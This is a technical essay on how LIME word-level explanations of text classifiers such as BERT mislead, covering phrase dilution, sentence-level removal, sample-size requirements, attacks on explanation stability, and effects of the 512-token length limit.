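Negation causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "positive" if a text contains "good" without "not", and 0 otherwise. Its output is $z_{\text{good}} - z_{\text{good}}z_{\text{not}}$, so in a long review that contains "not good", LIME gives "good" a weight of $1 - 0.63 = 0.37$ and "not" a weight of −0.63. The user sees "good" as evidence for the positive class, although deleting it from this review would not change the classifier's output.

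Mardaoui and Garreau tested a mixed case on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. Their classifier returned 1 if a text contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs of LIME with default settings, these three words got high weights, with "food" the highest, and the others got weights near zero. The table gives predicted weights of roughly 0.57 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the other two in a long text. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) reports the same pattern for classifiers of this form, where the lone word gets the highest weight and the two words of the pair get equal, lower weights.

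A transformer usually still responds partially to a phrase when some of its words are missing. "Want money back" probably still counts against a film, for example. The dilution applies only to the part of the response that needs the whole phrase, so the table is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect from BERT.

### Word lists from hospital records and developers' comments

Miok and colleagues found many such fragments in explanations of their length-of-stay classifier. They took LIME's top ten words for each of 20 discharge summaries and charted the 20 most frequent among those 200. These included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. Medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" became prominent after the researchers filtered out common function words and anything that wasn't alphabetic.

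They conclude that word-level explanations miss multi-word concepts, such as "chronic kidney disease" and "admit for observation". Both phrases come from the artificial note they wrote for another experiment, so they don't show how often the problem occurred in the 20 summaries. The chart also favours function words, because "and" can be selected in practically every summary, but "cystoscopy" can be selected only for patients whose notes mention one.

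Some of the highlighted function words probably result from deletion mode, which Miok and colleagues appear to have used. A long summary may contain "and" thirty times and "cystoscopy" once. Removing "and" then changes the text in thirty places, and LIME attributes the combined effect to one word. The same applies to the underscores, because LIME's splitter treats a run of underscores as a word. The summaries come from a de-identified database, so the underscores probably mark where names and dates used to be. If so, LIME removes all of these blanks at once.

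The classifier may also be partly at fault. Longer stays could produce notes with more dates, and therefore more blanks, and the classifier might be relying on the number of blanks. LIME would then have found a flaw in the classifier, as it did in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, where the classifier relied on message headers. "No" also has meaning in a medical note, where it usually belongs to a finding such as "no fever", but highlighting it alone is unhelpful because it omits the rest of the phrase.

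Filtering out function words makes LIME's list of highlighted words look better, but it also removes "no". Miok and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest identifying multi-word medical terms before filtering.

LIME's short word lists need correcting in other fields as well. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a tool that finds and replaces offensive words in software developers' comments. The tool uses LIME to select five words per comment. A score threshold then removes any polite words among them, and a pattern search catches offensive words that LIME missed. These corrections work because offensive words are fairly easy to list, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the phrases that predict a long hospital stay.

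### Phrase highlights on translations

*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) compares word highlights with phrase highlights directly. The model it explains is based on a multilingual version of BERT and scores how closely a sentence and its translation match in meaning. The phrase method first aligns the words of the two sentences and extracts matching pairs of phrases, along with phrases that have no counterpart. It then tries deleting each pair or unmatched phrase in turn and highlights the one whose deletion most raises the model's score, with a bonus for short phrases. It repeats this until the model scores the sentences as equivalent or no further deletion helps.

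The test used 418 English-French sentence pairs with subtle differences in meaning, and people had marked the words that caused those differences. This table gives the results for the English sentences, as percentages.

| Method | Share of words highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 50 | 39 | 48 | 43 |
| LIME | 30 | 45 | 37 | 41 |
| SHAP | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
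| Phrasal highlights | 37 | 58 | 61 | 59 |

Briakou and colleagues report an F1 of 62 for their method, and 64 on the French side. These numbers look like a mistake, because F1 should not exceed the average of precision and recall. They also match the F1 scores of a variant without the bonus for short phrases. The table instead uses F1 calculated from the reported precision and recall, which would be 57 for French. With either value, the method has a large lead over LIME, which scores 40 on the French side.

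LIME finds relevant words more often than chance, though it misses most of what people marked. Briakou and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP do worse than random highlighting, which is true of F1, but the random baseline gains recall by marking half of all words. If it marked only 30% of the words, as LIME does, its recall would drop to about 30% and its F1 to about 34.

The two methods also differ in more than the size of their highlights. The phrasal method uses information about which English words correspond to which French words, while LIME treats the two sentences as one collection of separate words. An ordinary sentiment classifier takes a single text, so there is nothing to align, and phrases could have a smaller advantage.

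People's own highlights are also an imperfect standard. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) examines highlights from people who also explained their judgements in writing. On average, the written explanations mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words, and many highlights covered entire clauses when the explanation discussed only a few words in them. A method that highlights phrases will agree better with such annotators partly because both highlight more words than necessary.

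Briakou and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, bilingual speakers looked for small differences in meaning in English-French and English-Spanish sentence pairs, with 12 participants for each language pair. Those who saw phrasal highlights were more accurate and agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 with highlights and 0.51 without them for French, and 0.52 with highlights and 0.33 without them for Spanish. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1.

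In the second study, 40 people looked for serious errors in English translations of Portuguese texts. Highlights helped them find more errors, especially where one or two changed words reversed the meaning. The highlights did not significantly improve precision. Some participants complained of false alarms, and some worried that relying on the highlights would make them overlook errors elsewhere.

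Both studies compared phrase highlights with no highlights. They are good evidence that phrase highlights can help people do this job, but they did not test whether LIME's single-word highlights would have helped just as much.

### What changes when LIME removes whole sentences?

Rychener and colleagues propose a simpler change, which is to remove whole sentences instead of words. A phrase nearly always lies within one sentence, so it disappears or survives as a unit. In terms of the dilution formula, $p$ becomes 1. (If the classifier needs evidence from three different sentences, the dilution returns with sentences in place of words.)

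Their first experiment measured how much each kind of removal disturbs BERT. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two altered versions of each, one without a random sentence and one without the same number of words chosen at random. They recorded the vector BERT produces to represent each whole text, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the original vectors and each altered set. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. It was 8.6 for removing words and 4.1 for removing sentences. Both versions lose the same number of words, so the difference comes from how the words are chosen.

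The second experiment tested whether a simple classifier (a random forest) could tell altered texts from intact ones using only these vectors. Each altered text was missing either five words or one sentence. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies on Wikipedia passages for four transformers.

| Altered text | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five words removed | 81% | 79% | 86% | 92% |
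| One sentence removed | 57% | 56% | 70% | 60% |

The average sentence in these passages has about 27 words, so removing five words takes out far less text than removing a sentence, yet it is easier to detect. The results were similar for Amazon reviews, *New York Times* articles and Reddit comments. RoBERTa is an exception, as sentence removal was easier to detect with it, with an accuracy of 76% on each of those three sources. Rychener and colleagues do not explain why.

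Both experiments damage the text only lightly, whereas LIME's copies lose half their words on average. Removing half the sentences in a passage could also be easy to detect.

Their other argument is that removing words produces far more possible copies than removing sentences. The passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, so there are about $2^{137.7}$, or $2.8 \times 10^{41}$, ways to keep or remove each word, but only about 34 ways to keep or remove each sentence. Twenty copies would cover 58% of the sentence combinations and practically none of the word combinations. This comparison overstates LIME's difficulty, because a linear surrogate can be fitted without sampling every combination. It needs one weight per distinct word, perhaps a hundred or so for a passage of this length. That is still many more than the six numbers (five weights and an intercept) needed when LIME removes whole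 sentences from a five-sentence passage.

Rychener and colleagues used this idea in a method called GUTEK. It splits the text into sentences, makes copies starting with those missing the fewest sentences, and fits an ordinary linear regression without a proximity kernel. For a five-sentence passage, ten copies are enough to remove each sentence individually and several pairs of sentences.

Rychener and colleagues tested GUTEK on QUACKIE, a benchmark they built from question-answering datasets. The classifier reads a question and a passage and decides whether the passage answers the question. The correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer, so the benchmark needs no human judgement about what looks important. To get sentence scores from LIME, they added up its word weights within each sentence. The table shows how well each method identified the correct sentence (intersection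 over union, in per cent) for two classifiers, one of them based on a question-answering model.

| Method | Copies | First classifier | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradient saliency | none | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Random scores | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |

With ten copies each, GUTEK finds the right sentence more than twice as often as LIME. A second measure, based on how highly each method ranks the right sentence, puts the methods in the same order. On a third measure, which compares the right sentence's weight with the spread of the other sentences' weights, LIME with 100 copies does about as well as GUTEK or slightly better, but random scores do nearly as well as both.

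QUACKIE suits GUTEK because the correct answer is always one whole sentence. GUTEK considers only sentences, so it can't be wrong about where the relevant passage begins or ends, while LIME gets no credit for finding the right words inside it. The sample sizes also suit GUTEK. With 10 or 100 copies, rather than its default of 5,000, LIME often has fewer data points than weights to estimate. Rychener and colleagues also tested LIME with 1,000 copies on a random subset of the texts and report that GUTEK still scored higher.

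GUTEK also differs from LIME by removing sentences instead of words and by staying much closer to the original text. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of either difference, and a version of LIME that removed only a few words at a time might close some of the gap.

Results from gradient saliency further weaken the case against scoring single words. This method uses the network's internals to estimate how sensitive the output is to each word, without removing any words. When Rychener and colleagues added up its word scores within each sentence, it matched GUTEK on the question-answering model but did worse on the first classifier. Word scores can therefore identify the right sentence if the method estimates them well. LIME's problems on this benchmark seem to come more from how it obtains its word weights than from the fact that it weights individual words.

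Sentence explanations can also make readers think the classifier used context that it ignored. Rychener and colleagues show a negative film review in which LIME highlights "worst", while GUTEK highlights the sentence calling an actor one of the worst villains. They favor the sentence because it tells the reader that the villain was bad, rather than the screenplay. However, the classifier was a random forest on TF-IDF vectors, which ignore word order, so it could not connect "worst" with "villains".

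Sentence-level removal has since spread to other tasks. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a new method for explaining text generated by language models. It compares the method with a version of LIME that removes sentences, on the grounds that removing tokens breaks the syntax and produces noisy results.

### Units between a word and a sentence

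A sentence is often too large a unit. A tweet may have only one, and a long sentence can contain evidence for both classes. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) introduced LIMSSE, an early attempt to use smaller units. Because the neural networks in that study were sensitive to word order, LIMSSE samples runs of one to six consecutive words from the text, using 3,000 samples per explanation. Neighbouring words therefore tend to appear together in the samples. However, the linear model still gives each word its own weight, so the explanation doesn't group words into phrases.

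Newer variants such as PR-LIME and MExGen are designed to highlight more coherent phrases or to explain generative models. Mihaila and colleagues object that such methods typically still mask tokens, so the classifier receives the same kind of broken text as it does with LIME.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (runs of consecutive words) on tasks where a model relates two pieces of text, such as checking a claim against evidence. If both the claim and the evidence mention the "Rodney King riots", a token explanation might highlight only "Rodney", while a span explanation links the two complete phrases. The method finds spans by scoring the interactions between tokens, treating them as a network, and looking for clusters of tokens that interact strongly.

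Span pairs did best on most of the properties Sun measured, but comprehensiveness traded off against agreement with human annotations. Comprehensiveness, one measure of faithfulness, is how much removing the highlighted text lowers the model's confidence. So the spans people find natural are not always the text the model depends on most. This is also a reason to be careful with Briakou and colleagues' results, because their comparison with LIME measured only agreement with people.

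A more radical option is to build a classifier that uses spans from the start. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) describes a classifier that extracts spans from a text and compares them with learned prototypes, which it shows to the user as readable examples. The paper reports better results than both interpretable and ordinary baselines on several benchmarks. This approach doesn't help someone who needs to explain a BERT classifier already in use.

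### In defence of single words

Highlighting single words has advantages. Despite their criticism, Rychener and colleagues concede that people can take in a few highlighted words at a glance, and that word-based methods may suit short texts such as tweets better. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly notes that LIME selects a few words and ignores the rest, and that this selectivity may be essential for an explanation people can use. A user who has to review hundreds of predictions is unlikely to read three highlighted sentences for each.

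People may also infer connections between scattered words when the surrogate model has none. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that highlighting neighbouring words changes how important people think a word is, and that the effect depends on whether the words form a unit. People may therefore read two adjacent highlighted words as a phrase, although LIME's surrogate gives each word its own weight and adds the weights.

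LIME may also highlight scattered words because the classifier relies on them. If a classifier adds up separate clues from across a review, highlighting "slow", "clumsy" and "overlong" is a faithful explanation, while highlighting a phrase would wrongly suggest that the classifier used its words together. Lopardo and Garreau found that when simple classifiers depend on the presence of known words, LIME reliably recovers those words. A fine-tuned transformer can behave much like these classifiers on easy texts.

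A user who suspects that a highlighted word belongs to a phrase can check with a few extra runs of the classifier, comparing the effect of deleting each word of the phrase separately from the original text with the effect of deleting the whole phrase. In the invented film review, deleting any one word of "I want my money back" lowers the probability by 0.50, and so does deleting all five. The separate effects add up to 2.50, five times the joint effect, so the words work as a unit. Deleting "slow", "clumsy" or "overlong" separately lowers the probability by 0.15, and deleting all three lowers it by 0.45, the sum of their separate effects, so LIME's scattered list is accurate for these words.

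## How many altered copies does a long text need?

By default, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of a text, regardless of its length. That is plenty for a tweet but often too few for a text of several hundred words. Two runs on the same long text can then produce different lists of words because LIME randomly deleted different words in each run.

A longer text has more word weights to estimate, and each tends to be smaller because the classifier's output can only vary between 0 and 1, and that variation is spread over more words. The random error in each weight, however, hardly depends on the length of the text. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of altered copies, so ten times as many copies make a weight only about three times as precise.

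### The noise in one word weight

The size of this error is easiest to calculate for a kernel so wide that all copies count equally, with no ridge penalty and many more copies than distinct words. Let $s$ be the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's prediction. Assume that $s$ is about the same whichever words are missing. The standard error of a word weight is then

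$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}\, s \approx \frac{2.45\, s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The 6 comes from how LIME deletes words. In copies that keep a fraction $u$ of the words, the variance of a word's presence is $u(1-u)$. LIME draws $u$ almost uniformly between 0 and 1, so this variance averages about 1/6. The variance of a regression coefficient is therefore about $s^2/(n/6) = 6s^2/n$. Mardaoui and Garreau get the same factor by inverting the matrix behind the regression. In the inverse, the entry for each word approaches $6 - 12/d$ for a text of $d$ distinct words.

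With a residual spread of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.010 at 5,000 copies and 0.003 at 50,000. Both are too large to distinguish a word with a true weight of 0.001 from noise. Even 540,000 copies would only reduce the standard error to 0.001, the size of the weight itself. LIME's default kernel makes the error slightly larger, because it gives little influence to the most damaged copies and so uses less of the data. With that kernel, the factor in the calculation is about 2.9 instead of 2.45.

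A spread of 0.3 is fairly large, since an output that jumped between 0 and 1 at random would have a spread of 0.5. If a better-fitting surrogate reduces the spread to 0.1, the errors are a third as large. If the classifier's output were a sum of separate word effects, the spread would be zero, and LIME would recover the weights almost exactly from slightly more copies than there are words. The noise therefore comes from both LIME's random sampling and the classifier's response to combinations of words.

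Suppose that deleting the whole text would change the output by 0.8 and that all its words share this effect equally. The last column shows how many copies would reduce the standard error to half the average weight, again with a spread of 0.3 and a wide kernel.

| Distinct words | Average word weight | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.020 | 5,400 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 34,000 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 540,000 |
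| 800 | 0.001 | 2.2 million |

The required budget grows with the square of the number of words. This is a strict test, because few users need every weight. At the default budget, a single decisive word with a weight of 0.3 is thirty standard errors from zero, so LIME will find it in a text of any length.

The top-k list can become unstable when a long text has no such word. If 800 words all had true weights of zero, sampling noise alone would give about ten of them weights above 0.026 or below −0.026 at 5,000 copies, enough to fill the default list. A word with a true weight of 0.02, twenty times the average in the last row of the table, could easily miss the list in one run and appear in the next.

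### A guarantee that needs more copies than there are atoms

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem on how LIME's word weights settle down gives an explicit budget that is large enough. It measures the error of the whole explanation, as the square root of the summed squared errors in its weights. Suppose the classifier's output never exceeds $M$ in size, where $M = 1$ for a probability. The error then stays below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, if

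$$n \geq \max\left\{2^9 \cdot 70^4\, M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\;\; 2^9 \cdot 70^2\, M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\} \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\nu$ is the kernel's bandwidth and $\epsilon$ must be smaller than $M$. Because of the ninth power, a text with twice as many distinct words needs at least 512 times as many copies to satisfy the condition.

For a review with 29 distinct words and the default bandwidth, the formula requires about $5 \times 10^{95}$ copies to limit the chance of an error above 0.1 to 5%. The standard-error calculation suggests that about 1,600 copies would bring the typical error of the whole explanation down to 0.1.

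These figures are compatible because the theorem gives a number of altered copies that is enough for LIME to be accurate, and fewer may also be enough. The proof has to cover every bounded classifier, and it replaces several quantities with much larger ones that are easier to handle. Most of the excess comes from the exponential term, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth.

The ninth power also comes mostly from the proof. One step bounds the size (the operator norm) of the inverse regression matrix by a multiple of $d^{3/2}$. The proof squares this bound, then squares it again when converting an error into a number of copies, which accounts for $d^6$ of the $d^9$. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that $d$ could replace $d^{3/2}$ in the bound, which would reduce $d^9$ to $d^7$. For a wide kernel, their formulas give the inverse matrix an actual size near 6, however long the text is.

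Their experiments also suggest that the bound is loose. For a review with 29 distinct words, the weights varied widely over 100 runs with 50 copies, but stayed close to the predicted values with 8,000. A review with 52 distinct words showed no visible loss of accuracy at the default number of copies. However, these experiments used only linear models and small decision trees, and a text with 52 distinct words is only about a paragraph long.

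### Running LIME again on BERT

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested how the number of altered copies affects explanations of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 copies with those made with the default 5,000. The texts were short messages labelled for gender bias (11 tokens on average), descriptions of medical symptoms (29 tokens) and film reviews (230 tokens).

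The average similarity was 82% for the messages, 84% for the symptom descriptions and 71.5% for the film reviews, which were the longest texts. When the budget was below about 4,000 copies, small changes in it produced very different explanations for the reviews.

This comparison can't show whether 5,000 copies are enough, because the explanation at 5,000 itself comes from one random draw. Burger and colleagues left tests of well over 5,000 copies to future work because of the computation required. They also used the ELI5 library's version of LIME, so their exact figures may not apply to the original package.

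The baseline for the second experiment gives a more direct measure, because it reran LIME on the same text with the same classifier. With 4,500 altered copies of each film review, about 83% of the top five words appeared in the top five again, so the rerun replaced nearly one of the five on average.

### An attack on the explanation

The second experiment was an attack called XAIFooler, which changes a few words so that LIME's explanation changes but the predicted class does not. It leaves the original explanation's top words alone. It tries replacing each of the other words in turn with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and keeps the replacement that changes the explanation most. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's explanation, while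 the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers.

The table shows how many of the leading words survived, averaged over the three classifiers. Burger and colleagues used fewer altered copies for the shorter texts, with 1,500 for the messages and 2,500 for the symptom descriptions.

| Texts | Words compared | Same text, LIME run again | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages (11 tokens) | Top 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |
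| Symptoms (29 tokens) | Top 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Film reviews (230 tokens) | Top 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |

Much of the apparent damage to the film reviews' explanations is sampling noise, since rerunning LIME without any attack also removes 17% of the leading words. The attack's effect is clearer in the rank changes, where the average score for how far the leading words moved was 5.5 after a rerun and 11.5 after the attack.

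On the shortest texts, random replacements changed the explanation nearly as much as the attack did. The attack could change at least three words, which is over a quarter of an 11-token message, so a large change in the explanation is unsurprising.

The classifier may also process the two texts differently even when it predicts the same class for both. Its probability for that class can fall from 0.95 to 0.60, and the words responsible may change too. If they do, the explanation should change as well. To attribute a change in the explanation to LIME, a researcher would need to show that the classifier's dependence on the words had stayed the same.

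These results are average changes, not success rates. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) counted an attack as successful when the similarity between the two explanations fell below a chosen threshold. They compared the earlier greedy search, which improves one text a word at a time, with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps ten altered texts, combines and mutates the best, and repeats this for up to ten generations.

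The next table gives success rates at a threshold of 50% on the two shorter datasets. The measures differ in what they count as similar. Rank-biased overlap compares ranked lists, giving most of the weight to the top words when its parameter is 0.5 and spreading the weight further down the list at 0.9. The Jaccard index counts shared words regardless of order, and Kendall's measure compares the order of pairs of words.

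| Similarity measure | Messages, greedy | Messages, genetic | Symptoms, greedy | Symptoms, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.5 | 45% | 47% | 22% | 50% |
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.9 | 5% | 12% | 13% | 35% |
| Jaccard index | 85% | 82% | 100% | 95% |
| Kendall's measure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of measure matters far more than the length of the text. By Kendall's measure LIME always fails, but by rank-biased overlap at 0.9 it usually withstands the attack. The longer texts tested are easier to attack by some measures and harder by others. Burger and Walter did not test texts of 100 words or more because doing so would have taken too much computation, so these results can't show whether long texts are more vulnerable.

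The samples are also small. Burger and Walter say they selected twenty texts from each dataset, but some of the percentages fit a sample of 17 or 23 texts better, so the two searches may not have covered exactly the same texts.

The genetic algorithm sometimes finds less noticeable changes than the greedy search. In one description of a rash, it replaced "covered" with "encompassed", and the similarity fell to 48.9%. The greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips" in the same text, which met all the formal constraints but changed where the rash was.

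Sampling noise may also make both searches look more successful than they are. If LIME draws fresh random copies for each candidate text, a search that picks the candidate whose explanation differs most will tend to pick one with large noise. Running LIME several more times on the final text would show how much of the difference is real.

### Fifty thousand copies of a cancer report

The clearest evidence that 5,000 copies can be too few comes from much longer texts. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used LIME to explain a classifier of cancer pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long. With the default 5,000 copies, the explanations changed from run to run. After running LIME repeatedly on hundreds of reports, the researchers judged that about 50,000 copies were close to the minimum for repeatable results.

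This classifier was a convolutional network, not a transformer. It detected patterns three to five words long and kept the strongest response to each pattern from anywhere in the report. A transformer could leave a larger or smaller residual spread on the same texts, so LIME could need a different number of altered copies to explain it.

The number of copies needed also depends on how many words the user wants. Dhaubhadel and colleagues asked for the top 40 words in each report, and the fortieth word is much harder to separate from those ranked near it than the first. They also don't give a numerical criterion for a repeatable explanation. Moving from 5,000 to 50,000 copies reduces the standard error by a factor of only 3.2, so many smaller weights would still be unreliable. Their finding is a good reason to check the default on long texts, but it doesn't show that 50,000 is the right number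 for every text.

Using more altered copies takes more compute because each one requires a forward pass, which is one run of the classifier on one text. Processing copies in batches saves time but does not reduce the number of forward passes.

| Copies per explanation | Forward passes for one explanation | Forward passes for 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 million |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 50 million |

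For the cancer reports, using more altered copies increased the time for one explanation from a few seconds to a few minutes. Dhaubhadel and colleagues estimate that 1,000 explanations would take roughly 80 hours. They switched to a gradient-based method, which takes about 50 minutes for 1,000 reports but requires access to the network's internals.

The time a transformer takes to classify the altered copies depends on its size, the length of the text and the hardware. If it classifies 500 copies a second, one explanation would take 10 seconds with LIME's default of 5,000 copies and 100 seconds with 50,000. A thousand explanations would take about 2.8 hours with 5,000 copies each and 28 hours with 50,000.

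Attacks are even slower because they need a new explanation for every candidate text. On a single graphics card, XAIFooler averaged about three minutes per short message with DistilBERT and over nine minutes per film review with RoBERTa.

### Can better-chosen copies reduce the cost?

LIME chooses its copies at random. For tabular data, *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) instead chooses them using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about getting the most information from a limited number of measurements. The method looks for the inputs that minimise the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix, a measure of their joint uncertainty.

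With one input variable, the best design is two points equally far from the input being explained, one on each side. The method divides its samples between these points and adds a little random noise to avoid measuring exactly the same point repeatedly. Stadler and colleagues tested it on a polynomial with one input variable, using 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs at each of 11 points. It was more accurate than ordinary LIME at almost all 11 points.

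This is very different from explaining a transformer's prediction on a text of hundreds of words. The method also assumes that the surrogate's bias is negligible, but a linear surrogate can be badly biased when the transformer responds to combinations of words.

The possible gain for text is limited too. A word is either present or absent, so the variance of its presence can't exceed 1/4. With the same residual spread, the best possible standard error is therefore $2s/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $2.45s/\sqrt{n}$ for LIME with a wide kernel. For the same precision, a perfect design would need two-thirds as many copies as LIME with a wide kernel, or about half as many as LIME with its default kernel. That saving would be useful, but 5,000 copies still could not match the precision of 50,000.

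The perfect design would also delete each word from half the copies, so the classifier would mostly process off-distribution text. Copies that lose only a tenth of their words are closer to the original but give less information about each word. Using them would take nearly twice as many copies as ordinary LIME with a wide kernel, unless the surrogate fitted them better. In the example with a spread of 0.3, the spread would have to fall to about 0.22 for both methods to need the same number of copies. It might well fall that far, because a classifier often behaves more linearly close to the original text.

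### Repeated runs and coarser units

Running LIME several times and averaging the weights shows the reader how much each weight varies. Ten runs of 5,000 copies give about the same precision as one run of 50,000 and take the same amount of computation. A weight of 0.03 that ranges from 0.02 to 0.04 across runs deserves more confidence than one that ranges from −0.03 to 0.09. Stadler and colleagues note that a feature can count in favour of a prediction in one run and against it in another.

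A user can estimate this spread with the bootstrap, without running the classifier again. The bootstrap draws 5,000 rows at random from the existing copies and outputs, allowing repeats, and fits the surrogate to them. Doing this a few hundred times gives a range for each weight, and each linear regression takes much less computation than 5,000 passes through a transformer. The method works best if the user keeps the weights of all the words, because top-k lists alone omit words that narrowly missed the cutoff.

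Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but doesn't make that explanation more accurate. It also hides the variation between runs that would have shown the user that the explanation was unstable.

The number of copies can also vary with the text. Stadler and colleagues mention a version of LIME by Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) that adjusts the number until the explanation is stable. This avoids generating 50,000 copies for a short review with one decisive word, though a text with many words of nearly equal importance could still need a very large number.

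For long texts, a coarse-to-fine search would probably reduce the number of copies the most. LIME would first remove whole sentences, as GUTEK does, and then remove single words only from the sentences that mattered most. Suppose the text with 800 distinct words has 40 sentences with an average weight of 0.02. By the same rule as before, the first stage would need about 5,400 copies.

Suppose the second stage covers three sentences with 60 distinct words between them, whose weights average 0.005. The rest of the text stays intact, so a residual spread of 0.1 is plausible, and 9,600 copies would be enough. Including the first stage, the total is 15,000 copies, compared with 2.2 million for estimating all 800 weights at once.

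These reductions are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they depend on the first stage choosing the right sentences. A clue spread thinly over the whole text, such as an unusual word that occurs once in every sentence, might not make any sentence stand out. The second stage also measures something slightly different, because the other sentences are present while it tests each word. If one of those sentences supplies the same evidence, the word may appear unimportant.

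### Stable explanations that are still wrong

More copies bring LIME's weights closer to those it would produce with an unlimited number. Those weights still depend on the kernel, the way LIME removes words and the use of a linear surrogate. Even with 5 million copies, LIME would rank "was" above "nice" for the imaginary classifier that fails on texts without a verb. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method that highlighted the first ten words of every text would also be perfectly stable.

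The LIME package adds its own error when it shows only some of the words. Suppose ten of a text's 800 distinct words each add 0.002 to the output, and the other 790 each add 0.001. With a very large number of altered copies, LIME would pick the right ten words every time, but the package then refits the surrogate using only those ten. Copies that keep more of the ten also tend to keep more of the other 790, so the ten words' weights in the new surrogate include effects of the other words.

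At the default bandwidth, each of the ten words would get a weight of about 0.058, which is 29 times its true effect. The list would be the same in every run, and the user would see ten words that look important in a text where no word matters much. Asking the package for all 800 words and then picking out the largest weights avoids this error without extra forward passes.

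## What happens when the text is longer than the model can read?

When a text exceeds the classifier's length limit, deleting early words moves later ones within the limit. LIME can therefore give a large weight to a word that had no influence on the original prediction.

BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT accept at most 512 tokens, and many documents are longer. According to *Linear Classifier* (2023), four datasets in LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal classification tasks, have document lengths above 512 words. Their lengths in tokens are even greater. The standard BERT setup cuts these documents off at the limit.

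The classifier's length limit distorts explanations of long texts. Researchers also impose their own length limits on which texts they explain at all, often because LIME takes so much computation on long ones.

### Words that the classifier never read

Suppose a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a text, and the original text has 800 different words, each a single token, with no punctuation. The classifier then ignores the last 288 words of the original.

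A perturbed copy fits within the limit once LIME has removed at least 288 words. LIME draws the number of removed words uniformly from 1 to 800, and 513 of those values are 288 or more, so about 64% of the copies fit whole. They are also the most damaged copies, so the proximity kernel reduces their influence. With $\psi(t)$ for the default kernel weight of a copy missing a fraction $t$ of its words, their share of the total weight is

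$$\frac{\int_{0.36}^{1}\psi(t)\,dt}{\int_0^1 \psi(t)\,dt} = \frac{0.175}{0.502} \approx 0.35$$

where 0.36 is 288/800. BERT's special markers at the start and end of a text take up two of the 512 places, but allowing for them changes both percentages by less than half a point.

Punctuation makes a bigger difference, because LIME deletes words but leaves the punctuation. *LIME with code*, a blog post by aiden-jeon, prints some of these copies for a newsgroup message. One copy has lost 49 of the message's 51 distinct words but still has about thirty punctuation marks, most of which would take a token each in BERT. If 100 of our 800 tokens are punctuation, the share of copies that fit drops to 59%, and their share of the kernel weight drops to 28%.

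By removing words, LIME can move a late word into the part of the text the classifier reads, even when the whole copy doesn't fit. Word 600 moves into the first 512 places once LIME has removed about 15% of the words before it. In a copy that keeps a fraction $u$ of the words, word $j$ ends up at about place $uj$, so the classifier can read it if $u$ is below $512/j$.

Now suppose that word $j$ adds 0.30 to the probability whenever the classifier reads it. We can calculate its weight as we did for phrases, by averaging its effect over all values of $u$. For a word past the limit, this gives

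$$\beta_j = 0.30 \times \frac{\int_0^{512/j} \psi(1-u)\,u(1-u)\,du}{\int_0^1 \psi(1-u)\,u(1-u)\,du}$$

With a long text, many copies and no ridge penalty, LIME gives word 600 a weight of 0.27 and word 800, the last in the text, a weight of 0.15. Yet deleting either word from the original would not change the prediction.

Common words cause another problem. If "the" occurs 40 times in the first 512 tokens of a document, removing it lets the model read 40 tokens that were past its limit, and LIME attributes their effect to "the". This could be another reason why function words such as "and" appeared so often in the explanations of hospital records, since some exceeded the classifier's limit of 1,024 tokens. It couldn't have happened if Miok and colleagues cut the records to that length before running LIME, but they don't say whether they did.

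The LIME package's display can also mislead, because in deletion mode it colours every occurrence of a highlighted word. If the word appears at positions 40 and 700, it colours both, even though the classifier never read as far as position 700.

### Why the length of the mask matters
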